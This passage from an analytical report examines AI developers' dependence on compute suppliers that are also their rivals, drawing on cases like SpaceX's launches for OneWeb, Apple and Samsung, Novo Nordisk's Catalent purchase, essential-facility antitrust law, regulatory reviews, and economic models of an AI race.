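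OneWeb confirmed a spectrum agreement with SpaceX but said it was unrelated to the launches, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX Reportedly Strong-Arms Spectrum From Rivals*. The two companies announced the agreement on 13 June 2022, twelve weeks after the launch contract. They asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to disregard their earlier spectrum complaints against each other and to approve both companies' next networks quickly, SpaceNews reported. OneWeb therefore gained from the agreement too, but the agreement could still have been part of what OneWeb gave SpaceX in return for the launches.

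Amazon had more alternatives than OneWeb but ended up needing SpaceX as well. It placed nearly all of its first 80 launch orders with SpaceX's competitors: United Launch Alliance (ULA), Arianespace and Blue Origin, which belongs to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Their new rockets were delayed, and late in 2025 Amazon bought ten more Falcon 9 launches from SpaceX. In its January application to the FCC, Amazon put the total at 13, three of which SpaceX had already flown. By March 2026 Amazon had more than 200 satellites loaded and waiting for rockets, and it had slowed production to match.

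While SpaceX was selling Amazon these launches, it opposed Amazon before the regulator, the FCC. Amazon's licence required it to have 1,616 satellites, half of its planned network, in orbit by 30 July 2026. It had launched only 180 when it asked for two more years. The FCC licenses networks in rounds, and networks in later rounds must avoid interfering with those in earlier ones. SpaceX wanted Amazon's late satellites moved to a new round, where they would have lower priority, but it did not object to the late launches themselves.

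The FCC's decision, *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), lets Amazon keep launching, but satellites that missed the deadline lose their priority until March 2028 or until half the network is working, whichever comes first. The FCC wanted a second large network because SpaceX was the only company selling broadband from low orbit to American consumers.

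Amazon has since fallen further behind. It had told the FCC to expect about 700 satellites by July 2026, but had just over 400 in late November (Jewett, *Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites*, 2026). It had still not started its internet service, and a ULA rocket carrying 40 of its satellites had failed nine days earlier (The Straits Times, *Amazon launches satellites for network to rival Elon Musk’s Starlink*, 2026). Amazon responded by bringing some of its SpaceX launches forward (Akten, *Amazon Uydu Fırlatmalarında SpaceX ile Takvimi Hızlandırdı*, 2026). In December it ordered 120 launches from Blue Origin for more than 5,000 satellites, but these flights will not begin until 2029 (Amazon, 2026).

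SpaceX had a motive to refuse to sell Amazon launches. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's connectivity business, mainly Starlink, brought in $11.4 billion in 2025, while launches and other space work brought in about $4.1 billion. At a list price of roughly $70 million each, ten Falcon 9 launches would earn a one-time total of about $700 million, or 6 percent of 2025 connectivity revenue. SpaceX could easily lose more than that if the launches helped Amazon become a serious competitor to Starlink. It sold them anyway, perhaps because Amazon would eventually have found other rockets, or because a refusal might have led to a competition case.

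### How far Musk's comparison holds

SpaceX's launch record supports Musk's claim about access. In 2022, as in 2026, SpaceX sold spare capacity to competitors during a shortage. It made room by putting paying customers ahead of its own Starlink flights in 2022, and Anthropic ahead of Grok in 2026. The record gives much weaker support for his claim about fair terms, because the prices are secret and the dispute over spectrum is unresolved.

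The comparison fails because SpaceX has more power over Anthropic after the sale than it had over OneWeb. OneWeb needed SpaceX's cooperation for only a handful of launch days, and SpaceX could not take back a satellite once it was in orbit. Anthropic's rented chips stay in SpaceX's buildings, so Anthropic needs SpaceX's cooperation every day, and SpaceX can recover the chips on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end.

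SpaceX was also well ahead of its launch customers. In June 2022 it had 2,404 Starlink satellites in orbit and OneWeb had 427, so a few more launches for OneWeb were no great threat. In AI, SpaceX is behind its customer, which for now makes it more willing to rent out chips that Grok cannot use profitably. If Grok caught up, SpaceX would have a new reason to want the chips back, and its conduct towards OneWeb would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

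Delay is also less dangerous for a satellite company than for an AI developer. Amazon missed its deadline by a wide margin, but the FCC preserved most of its rights because it wanted more than one network. No regulator protects an AI developer that falls behind. SpaceX probably also learns less about a rival from launching its satellites than a computing supplier learns about an AI developer. SpaceX must know the satellites' size and weight and when they will be ready, but operators already publish much of their plans in licence applications, while Anthropic's chip orders are not public in that detail.

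### Samsung makes the iPhone's processors

Apple began to rely on Samsung when the two companies hardly competed. Samsung supplied memory for the iPod and then the processor, screen and memory for the first iPhone in 2007. Samsung entered the smartphone market itself about 18 months after the iPhone's launch, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Apple started to design its own processors, but Samsung still made them.

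By 2012 Apple was spending about $10 billion a year on Samsung components, half of it on processors, according to an estimate by the analyst Mark Newman in the Wall Street Journal's *Apple Finds It Difficult to Divorce Samsung* (2013). In 2012 a US court awarded Apple $1 billion, a fifth of its estimated processor spending that year, because Samsung had copied the iPhone. Samsung appealed, and the companies did not settle until 2018 (Barrett, 2023, *How TSMC convinced Apple it would be a trustworthy partner*).

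Samsung could have stopped the iPhone by withholding processors, because Apple had no other source. There is no sign that it tried, and a cut-off would have hurt Samsung's chip division almost as badly as it hurt Apple. Newman estimates that Apple provided about 17 percent of the sales of Samsung's whole component business. Pixel Envy's *Apple Adds Chip Supplier* cites a figure from the research firm IC Insights that puts Apple's share of Samsung's processor revenue at around 83 percent.

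Apple's executives worried more about bargaining power and information. They disliked giving sales forecasts to a competitor, even though Samsung promised to keep its component and phone executives from exchanging information. Barrett notes that Samsung could have learned about iPhone features through its manufacturing work. Whether it did is hard to establish, since anyone could study an iPhone once it was on sale. Advance knowledge was the greater risk, and the screen analyst Hiroshi Hayase told the Journal that a company that buys screens from a competitor reveals key information about its next product.

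Apple moved the easier components away from Samsung first. It paid Toshiba $500 million in advance for memory in 2009 and stopped using Samsung's iPhone screens in 2010. By 2013 Samsung's share of Apple's flash memory had fallen from a majority to less than 10 percent. But Sharp missed the deadline for a new iPad screen in 2012, so Apple had to launch the tablet mainly with Samsung's screens. A year later Samsung agreed to buy 3 percent of Sharp, one of Apple's alternative suppliers.

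Processors took much longer. The dates below come from the Journal, Kundojjala and colleagues, and Acquired's interview with TSMC's founder, *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late 2010 | Apple asks TSMC to make its processors |
| Early 2011 | TSMC offers half the volume; Apple pauses the talks to consider Intel |
| June 2013 | Apple and TSMC sign a contract |
| 2014 | TSMC delivers its first iPhone processors |
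| 2015 | Samsung gets more than 60 percent of the next generation |
| 2016 | Apple stops using Samsung's processor factories |

Apple therefore needed about three and a half years to get its first processors from TSMC and nearly six to leave Samsung. This was partly because TSMC had to borrow billions of dollars to build the factories, and Chang would commit to only half of what Apple wanted. He also refused to let Apple invest in TSMC or reserve its own factory space, the Journal reported. The early chips added to the delay because they did not meet Apple's standards for speed and power use.

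Apple might also have turned to Intel. Chang recalls that Apple's Tim Cook told him Intel "just does not know how to be a foundry", meaning a manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. Kundojjala and colleagues instead write that Intel's chief executive turned Apple down because he thought the volume would not justify the low profit margin.

Samsung won orders from Apple again in 2015 because it had lost the earlier one. TSMC had developed a 20-nanometre process for Apple, which delayed its work on the next generation. Samsung could skip the 20-nanometre process and was ready about half a year sooner. Chang was shocked when Apple gave Samsung its first orders for the new generation. Apple wanted to stop depending on its competitor, but not enough to accept a later or worse chip.

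Samsung lost Apple as a customer, and no other buyer could quickly replace it. Samsung's logic-chip division had made an operating profit of about 1 trillion won in 2012. In 2014 an analyst at IBK Securities expected it to lose 877 billion won, about $850 million, as demand from its main customers fell. Apple's yearly spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, though Samsung would probably not have received all of that even if Apple had stayed.

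Apple mainly lost time and bargaining power, and it never became independent. It had moved from a supplier that competed with it to TSMC, which did not, but by 2020 only TSMC could make its processors in the volume and quality it needed. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that leaving TSMC would have cost Apple $2 billion to $5 billion in redesign and testing, and led to two to three years of inferior products.

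### What Apple's experience suggests about AI suppliers

Amazon is the Anthropic supplier that most resembles Samsung. Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, as Apple was of Samsung's processor factories. Anthropic's payments are a very small part of Amazon's total revenue, but Samsung's experience suggests that Amazon has a stronger interest in keeping Anthropic than that share implies. The managers of a chip business care about its largest customer, however small that customer is to the whole company. Amazon would also find it hard to attract other users to Trainium if Anthropic, the best-known one, left.

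The comparison with Samsung fits Google less well, because Samsung had no other processor customer of Apple's size, while Google would more easily find other uses for machines that Anthropic gave up.

Apple's slow exit is only a partial guide to how long an AI developer would need to switch suppliers. Apple had to adapt each chip design to a new factory and wait while TSMC learned to make it. Anthropic has already adapted Claude to several types of chip, so its wait would depend mainly on when another supplier had spare machines.

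The greater difference is that waiting would harm a frontier developer more than it harmed Apple. Samsung kept delivering while Apple looked for a replacement, and Apple released a new iPhone every year. Frontier developers are growing much faster than Apple was. By Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's compute grew more than fivefold in 2025. A three-year search for another supplier could leave a developer too far behind to compete, even if it kept access to its existing machines.

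Apple and Samsung could also both prosper, because phone buyers differ in what they want and what they can pay, so Samsung could not have taken the whole market by crippling the iPhone. It is less clear that several frontier developers can survive, given how much each must earn to pay for its next model. If a supplier came to believe that only one or two would survive, it might value a competitor's failure more than Samsung ever valued Apple's.

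### Novo Nordisk's owner buys a plant that Lilly needs

The Danish company Novo Nordisk and its American competitor Eli Lilly lead the market for GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. In 2024 neither could make enough. One bottleneck was fill-finish, the sterile filling of syringes and injection pens, and both companies paid the American contractor Catalent to do some of it.

In February 2024 Novo Holdings, the investment company that controls Novo Nordisk, agreed to buy Catalent for $16.5 billion and then sell three of Catalent's nearly 50 sites to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. Davis Polk's *FTC clearance of Novo Nordisk acquisition of certain Catalent sites* lists the three as Anagni in Italy, Brussels, and Bloomington in Indiana, with more than 3,000 employees in total. About 6 percent of the sites accounted for two thirds of the purchase price, which indicates how scarce filling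 capacity had become.

Lilly objected at once. According to pharmaphorum's *Could Novo-Catalent deal face antitrust hurdles?*, Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, told the Financial Times that regulators should examine the deal closely because more than 100 Catalent customers planned to compete with Novo Nordisk in some way. Lilly's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, confirmed that Lilly had products at the sites and said its main concern was continuity of supply, according to MedCity News.

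On a call in August, Ricks spoke of the "oddity of your main competitor being also your main contract manufacturer", according to BioSpace's *Novo Holdings Gets FTC's Go-Ahead for Contentious $16.5B Catalent Acquisition*. He also said that Lilly relied on one Catalent site for GLP-1 and other diabetes drugs, so Lilly depended on Catalent for only part of its production.

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a second danger in October 2024. She wrote that buying Catalent could give Novo Nordisk, which had 55 percent of the GLP-1 market (Senator Warren's office, 2024), "unprecedented visibility into and control over its competitor's production capacity" (quoted in BioSpace's *Pressure Mounts on Novo’s $16.5B Catalent Buy Amid FTC Review*). Novo Nordisk could learn how much Lilly planned to sell, and could put its own drugs first. It had promised to honour all of Catalent's existing contracts, but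 this did not oblige it to renew them.

Regulators allowed the purchase after ten months. The European Commission reasoned that customers could switch to other contract manufacturers, according to BioSpace's *Novo, Catalent $16.5B Deal Wins EU Blessing as US Antitrust Scrutiny Mounts*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded more information in May 2024 and later cleared the purchase despite opposition from unions and consumer groups. Novo Holdings completed it on 18 December 2024 (Novo Holdings, 2024).

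There is no public sign that Novo Nordisk then held back Lilly's drugs, although little is known about how much the plants still fill for Lilly. Any disruption cannot have been crippling, because Lilly overtook Novo Nordisk in the American GLP-1 market in 2025. Lilly had also been building its own factories, and had announced a $2.5 billion plant in Germany for injectable drugs three months before the Catalent deal.

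### What if a competitor bought a neutral cloud?

Lilly chose a neutral contractor, but the owner of Lilly's competitor then bought it. The same could happen to an AI developer that rents from CoreWeave, Lambda or Nscale to avoid Google and Amazon. These specialist clouds need a lot of outside money, and a hyperscaler or SpaceX could afford to buy some of them. A contract with a neutral seller therefore protects a developer better if it specifies what happens if the seller is bought.

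The European Commission's reasoning would be less reassuring in a compute shortage, because other suppliers can help a customer only if they have spare capacity. A list of cloud companies does not show how many have chips available. Lilly faced a similar problem because filling capacity was scarce in 2024, but it could expand its own plants. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, so they would have less capacity of their own to fall back on.

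Patents also made delay less harmful to Lilly, because no competitor could legally copy its GLP-1 drug, which would still be valuable after a year of shortages. An AI model can lose its lead within months when a competitor releases a better one. However, sterile plants need regulatory approval before they can fill a particular drug, whereas AI developers need no such approval to move to a new data centre.

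The information risk is similar in both industries, since the owner of a filling plant sees a customer's orders and delivery dates much as a cloud company does. But Novo Nordisk could do little with that knowledge while it was too short of capacity to fill extra pens and take Lilly's customers. A cloud company with its own frontier model could use the knowledge more directly, by moving chips to that model before its customer's next release.

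## Facilities that the law made rivals share

OneWeb, Apple and Lilly had no general right to a competitor's rockets or factories. American law normally lets a company refuse to serve a rival for almost any reason. In a few cases, however, courts have ordered a company to serve its competitors because they could not do business without something it controlled, which lawyers call an essential facility.

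Such orders deal with one kind of foreclosure. Competition authorities usually ask whether a supplier can harm a rival by withholding supply or worsening its terms, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether the market would become less competitive as a result. Harm to one company is not enough to show that the market has become less competitive. If Google charged Anthropic more and Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, the market might be as competitive as before.

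### The bridges and yards of St. Louis

In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. government challenged a group of railways that had taken control of every practical way into the city. Twenty-four railways met at St. Louis, but none passed through it, and about half ended on the Illinois side of the Mississippi. Those lines had to cross the river to reach the city's industries or connect with railways on the other side.

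Six railways set up the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis in 1889 under an agreement with the financier Jay Gould. It bought the Eads Bridge, the main station and the tracks that served them. Its two competitors were a ferry company that carried railway wagons and the Merchants' Bridge, which opened in 1890. Congress had barred shareholders in any other bridge company from owning shares in the Merchants' Bridge, but it later lifted the ban and the association took control of the bridge. When the Rock Island railway tried to buy the ferry company to get its own entrance to St. Louis, the association's owners bid against it. They eventually let Rock Island join them, and the association absorbed the ferry company.

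By the time of the lawsuit, the association had 14 owners, each of which chose one director. New members needed the directors' unanimous consent, so any owner could keep a competitor out. Other railways apparently paid the same charges as the owners, but they had no guaranteed right to use the facilities.

Both bridges were open to any railway that paid the toll. The bottleneck was the track connecting them to the railways' lines. On the Missouri side, the Eads Bridge ended at the foot of high hills, and the narrow valley through them was already full. A railway that wanted its own route would have needed a bridge, a way through the hills and land in a crowded city. The association's lawyers called the cost to any one company "prohibitive".

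The Court thought a single system was useful and wanted to keep it, but to open it to everyone. It gave the companies 90 days to submit a plan with these main terms:

- Any existing or future railway could become a joint owner on equal terms.
- A railway that did not want to be an owner could use the facilities at as nearly as possible the same cost.
- The owners would no longer have to send all their river traffic through the association.
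- The association would stop imposing a special charge on some short-distance traffic.
- The district court would settle disputes about access.

If the companies could not agree on such a plan, the court would break the system into its three original parts. The owners had already agreed to set charges that only covered costs, and outsiders could pay the same, so the judges did not have to calculate a fair price.

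### Power lines and telephone lines

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that lasted 10 to 20 years. When its franchises in four towns expired, the residents voted to set up their own electricity systems. The towns would have to buy power wholesale, and two of them, Elbow Lake and Hankinson, could get it only over Otter Tail's lines. Otter Tail, acting alone, refused to sell them power or to carry power that others were willing to sell. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise.

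In *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co* (1971), the federal district court in Minnesota ordered the company to sell power to such towns and carry power for them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that part of the order in 1973 by four votes to three. The majority found that Otter Tail had used its lines to protect its retail business, while the dissenters would have left the matter to the Federal Power Commission. The Commission could order a company to connect a town, but could not make it build more generating plants or sell power that its existing customers needed. These limits would also matter for compute.

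Lawyers now usually quote a test from *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. MCI had built radio towers between Chicago and St. Louis to sell private long-distance lines to businesses. It could reach those businesses only over local lines that AT&T's companies controlled, and AT&T refused some of the connections. In April 1974, one day after an appeals court lifted an order requiring AT&T to provide the connections, AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later, the Federal Communications Commission ordered AT&T to restore them. In internal documents, AT&T discussed "buying time" through "delaying tactics".

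The court set out four things that a competitor must prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

AT&T's local network met all four conditions. MCI could not sensibly lay millions of miles of its own cable, and AT&T had shown no legitimate business or technical reason for its refusal. The court upheld the jury's finding on this point but rejected some others, and it ordered a new trial on the damages, which had come to $1.8 billion after the tripling that antitrust law requires.

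### The case against forced sharing

The U.S. Supreme Court was much more sceptical in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required local telephone companies to share their networks, and Verizon had left many competitors' orders unfilled. Regulators had already made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law and lost.

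Justice Antonin Scalia gave three general objections to forced sharing. It gives a company less reason to build something it would have to share, and its rivals less reason to build an alternative. It requires judges to act as "central planners" who set prices, quantities and other terms. It may also help competitors collude, because they have to negotiate with each other. He added that the Supreme Court had "never recognized" the essential facilities doctrine, and that the doctrine had no purpose where a regulator could already compel access.

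The objection about incentives is stronger for AI than it was for St. Louis, where the bridges and yards already existed. SpaceX would have less reason to build data centres in Arizona and Texas if a court could make it share them at cost. Prices would also be hard to set. SpaceX's two customers pay very different amounts per chip, and GPU rents change quickly, so a judge would have to keep revising any order. The worry about collusion is weaker, because frontier developers already negotiate constantly with the rivals that supply them.

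*Trinko* did not overturn the earlier cases. The Court distinguished *Otter Tail* because that company already sold other customers the service it refused to sell the towns. It placed *Aspen Skiing* (1985) "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law prohibits. In that case, the owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company would not sell its rival tickets even at full retail price, which suggested that it was giving up profit to harm a competitor.

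A developer that lost its cloud contract would probably do better to rely on *Aspen Skiing* than on the four-part test, because cloud companies already sell computing to the public. If SpaceX gave up Anthropic's rent and left the chips idle, it would look as if SpaceX were sacrificing income to hurt a rival. If SpaceX instead used the chips for Grok or found a tenant who paid more, it would have an ordinary business reason. In either case, Anthropic would also have to show that SpaceX had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it.

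### Where European law goes further

European Union law started with a similarly strict rule. In *Oscar Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company must share such a facility only if refusing would eliminate competition from the rival, has no objective justification and would leave the rival with no actual or potential substitute. It was not enough that the publisher was too small to afford its own network.

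The same court limited this rule in February 2025. Google had refused to let an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers run on Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that the app's maker did not have to prove that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had designed the system for other companies' apps as well as its own. Google could still refuse if access was technically impossible or would make the system less secure.

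Amazon, Google and Microsoft likewise built their clouds for outside customers, so a developer might not have to prove that a cloud was indispensable, though it would still have to prove that the supplier was dominant. Colossus 1 is a less clear case, because xAI built it for Grok and SpaceX rented it out only later.

### The four parts applied to AI compute

| Part of the test | A supplier-rival's data centre | TSMC's factories |
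|---|---|---|
| Monopoly control | Fails | Probably met |
| Rivals cannot duplicate it | Usually fails | Met for several years at least |
| Denied to a competitor | No known refusal | Fails, because TSMC does not compete with its customers |
| Feasible to provide | Doubtful during a shortage | Doubtful during a shortage |

**Monopoly control.** American courts rarely find a monopoly below half of a market, and even Google, the largest owner of AI compute, has only about a quarter of the world total. SpaceX's fleet of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 equalled about 7 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. A developer could argue for a narrower market, such as large blocks of capacity available within three months. SpaceX may have had few competitors in that market when Anthropic approached the company in April 2026, but a court would want evidence of lasting market power. TSMC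 is much closer to a monopolist, since it makes the processors for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

**Duplication.** xAI brought the first part of Colossus 1 online in about four months, and Anthropic is leasing sites of its own. Other data centres take years to build, and that delay could be disastrous for a developer that is falling behind. But a long wait is weaker evidence that a facility can't be duplicated than the hills and river at St. Louis, which would have been just as hard to cross a decade later. The evidence is stronger for TSMC's factories, because moving a chip design to another manufacturer takes years, and Samsung and Intel have spent heavily without catching up.

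There is no public sign that a supplier has denied access to a frontier developer it competes with. Google did not meet all of Anthropic's needs in the spring of 2026, but it may have had no machines to spare. TSMC also gives customers less than they ask for. Otter Tail and AT&T withheld access to protect their own sales to the public, but TSMC has little comparable motive, since it sells neither AI models nor chips of its own design and holds only a small stake in Anthropic.

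**Feasibility.** AT&T could connect MCI without taking telephone service away from anyone else. The Seventh Circuit stressed that MCI had not asked AT&T to abandon its facilities, and cited an earlier case that allowed owners to refuse access to a building because space was limited. A GPU running Claude cannot run Grok at the same time, so during a chip shortage a court order to share would take capacity from one developer to give it to another. When chips were plentiful, the order would be easier to carry out, but the developer seeking access could probably buy capacity elsewhere.

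A claim against a supplier that is also a rival would thus most likely fail to show monopoly control, and a claim against TSMC would most likely fail to show denial to a competitor. The closest AI equivalent of St. Louis would be a group of developers or chip designers that jointly bought up scarce factory capacity and voted on who else could use it. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated such joint action as more dangerous than a single company's refusal, and easier to remedy because a court can order the group to admit outsiders on equal terms. No AI companies are publicly known to have formed such a group.

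### What the American study found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a study of AI partnerships in January 2024, using its power to demand confidential documents without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC counted more than $20 billion of investment across the three and noted that each cloud company also developed its own AI models.

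The FTC published the results in a January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. Because the staff could read the contracts, they could establish that the suppliers held shares in the developers and their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that the partnerships could reduce other companies' access to computing and engineers, make it harder for the developers to switch suppliers, and give the suppliers sensitive information that others lacked.

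The report did not establish that any of this had harmed competition, and it expressly did not judge whether anyone had acted illegally. It gave the staff's views, not the commissioners'. Ferguson (2025) agreed with only part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, three days before President Trump made him the FTC's chairman. In August, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

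There is no public sign that the study led to a case against any of the three partnerships. American interest in the wider industry has continued, including the inquiries into Nvidia. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, wrote in December that regulators in the United States and Europe were investigating the risk of monopolies in key parts of the AI supply chain.

### Britain's three decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the same partnerships counted as mergers and decided it had no power to investigate any of them further.

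| Partnership | Date of decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained influence in 2019 but had not since gained control |

In the Microsoft case, the CMA took into account that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's computing in January 2025. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Neither authority assessed whether the partnership was good for competition.

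The CMA's decisions on Anthropic may also be out of date. The threshold for UK sales has since risen from £70 million to £100 million, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so its UK sales have very probably passed the new threshold. Google has also bought roughly $10 billion more of its shares. These shares carry no votes, but influence can also come from contracts and from a developer's dependence on its supplier, so the CMA could decide differently if it reviewed a new transaction.

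A separate British inquiry into the whole cloud market ended in July 2025. DCD's *Competition is not working well*, titled after the CMA's conclusion, reported that Amazon and Microsoft would face further investigations. Those investigations could lead the CMA to give the two companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for their conduct. The inquiry did not establish that either company had withheld AI chips from a rival.

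### Europe's new rules for Amazon and Microsoft

The European Union took the most concrete action of 2026, using the Digital Markets Act. This law imposes duties on very large digital services, known as gatekeepers, without first requiring proof that they have abused their position. *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Commission was about to publish preliminary findings against Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The Commission later confirmed both clouds as gatekeepers and gave the companies six months to comply, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft Azure, AWS to face extra EU competition checks*.

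One of those duties bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, which bears directly on Anthropic's worry about what its suppliers can learn. Another requires gatekeepers to let customers switch services and take their data with them. The act applies to services offered in the EU, so it is uncertain whether the ban covers Anthropic's chip orders for data centres in the United States.

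The act does not give developers a right to computing power. Its requirement to offer access on fair terms covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not cloud services, so Amazon can still decide how many Trainium chips to rent to Anthropic. The designation also leaves out Google's cloud and SpaceX, the two suppliers that compete most directly with Anthropic.

In December the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, signalled more investigations into AI and cloud services, and possible new rules requiring cloud providers to let customers use competitors at the same time, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). Such rules would most help developers that have built their systems around a single cloud. Anthropic can already move its work between suppliers, so it would gain little unless a supplier also had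 spare chips.

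## How shared suppliers change the race

Courts are unlikely to make Google or SpaceX rent chips to a competitor, so who gets compute depends mostly on what suppliers find profitable. Their choices can change the overall speed of AI development, or move compute from one developer to another without changing that speed much. Anthropic clearly gained from renting Colossus 1, for example, but those machines might otherwise have gone to Grok.

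| Case | Main effect within a year | Main effect over several years |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX rents to Anthropic | Moves chips from Grok to Claude, and puts idle ones to work | Rent helps pay for new data centres |
| Microsoft as OpenAI's only cloud | Slowed OpenAI | OpenAI went to Oracle and others, which agreed to build more |
| Nvidia's guarantees | Steer some chips to small clouds | Help more data centres open |
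| TSMC and the memory makers | Limit everyone's growth; early orders favour some buyers | Orders help pay for new factories |
| The Pentagon's ban, if enforced | Would have moved compute from Anthropic to its competitors | Uncertain |

Most of the short-term effects shift chips between developers, while most of the long-term effects add chips.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later research builds on. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it is as happy for a competitor to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it finds a competitor's success as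 bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. When none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and the enmity e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If every team knows every team's capability, those chances rise to 67 and 83 percent. Halving the enmity in that case lowers the chance for two teams from 67 to 42 percent.

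The model does not include suppliers, but they could affect all of these inputs. Renting computing power lets more teams compete, owning shares in a competitor may reduce enmity, and a cloud company learns something about its customers' plans.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) added a price for compute. Each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. When the players are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance improves. For this to happen when performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute devoted to them, a 1 percent gain in performance must reduce safety by more than 1 percent.

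A supplier could also favour one developer. Jensen and colleagues found that a very large subsidy to one player improves safety, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it is free to be careful. A small subsidy can reduce safety. AMD's share warrants for OpenAI are far too small to stop OpenAI's competitors from keeping up.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to cover this period, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would use half their compute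 for research. Because the results rest on these assumptions, the large gap between the two durations is more informative than either number.

In this model, installed compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do. Further calculations made for this report with Gan's formula show that this growth cancels much of the effect of their restraint.

| Growth of installed compute | Share spent on capability research | Length of the period |
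|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 50% | 18 months |
| Doubles every six months | 25% | 22 months |
| Doubles every year | 50% | 22–23 months |
| None | 50% | 32 months |
| Doubles every six months | About 0.06% | 69 months |
| None | About 10.5% | 69 months |

Halving the growth rate of compute adds about as much time as halving the research share. To take 69 months while compute keeps doubling, laboratories would have to stop nearly all capability research. Chip factories therefore matter greatly to any plan for a long slowdown, even though they are fixed in Gan's model.

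### Two buyers and a fixed supply

The next example is also this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Two developers compete for a prize worth V, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined compute.

1. A developer with x gigawatts faces a competitor with y. One more gigawatt raises its expected winnings by about Vy/(x + y)².
2. It buys until that gain equals the price, p. If the two developers are alike, each buys V/(4p), so together they want V/(2p).
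3. If suppliers can deliver only Q gigawatts, the price rises until the developers want exactly that much, which gives p = V/(2Q).

With a prize of $400 billion and 10 gigawatts for sale, a gigawatt costs $20 billion. Each of the two developers buys 5 gigawatts for $100 billion. If the prize doubles, the price doubles to $40 billion and each developer still gets 5 gigawatts. A third identical developer would raise the original price to about $27 billion, again without adding any compute.

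Restraint by one developer does not reduce the total either. If one developer limits itself to 2.5 gigawatts, the price falls to $10 billion and its competitor buys the other 7.5 gigawatts. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but there the reason is that the others slow down only part of the way.

The example leaves out new supply. If suppliers could build as much as anyone wanted at $20 billion a gigawatt, doubling the prize would double the compute to 20 gigawatts. In practice, supply is nearly fixed for a year or so and then grows, as TSMC's rising investment shows. A more valuable prize therefore mostly raises prices at first and speeds up the race later.

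Frontier developers can outbid other users, who still use most of the world's AI compute, so the developers' supply can grow faster than total output. The example also ignores inference revenue. Each gigawatt earns fees from customers, which makes it worth more than its effect on the race, and a developer would keep buying some compute even without competitors.

### Why a competitor would rent out its chips

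In this report's other example, the supplier is also a rival developer. It owns K gigawatts and its competitor owns b. Each again wins in proportion to its compute, but the prize is worth more to the competitor, perhaps because it has more customers ready to buy its next model.

Renting moves compute from the supplier to the buyer without changing the total, K + b. Each gigawatt is worth a firm's prize divided by K + b, so it is worth more to the buyer, whose prize is larger.

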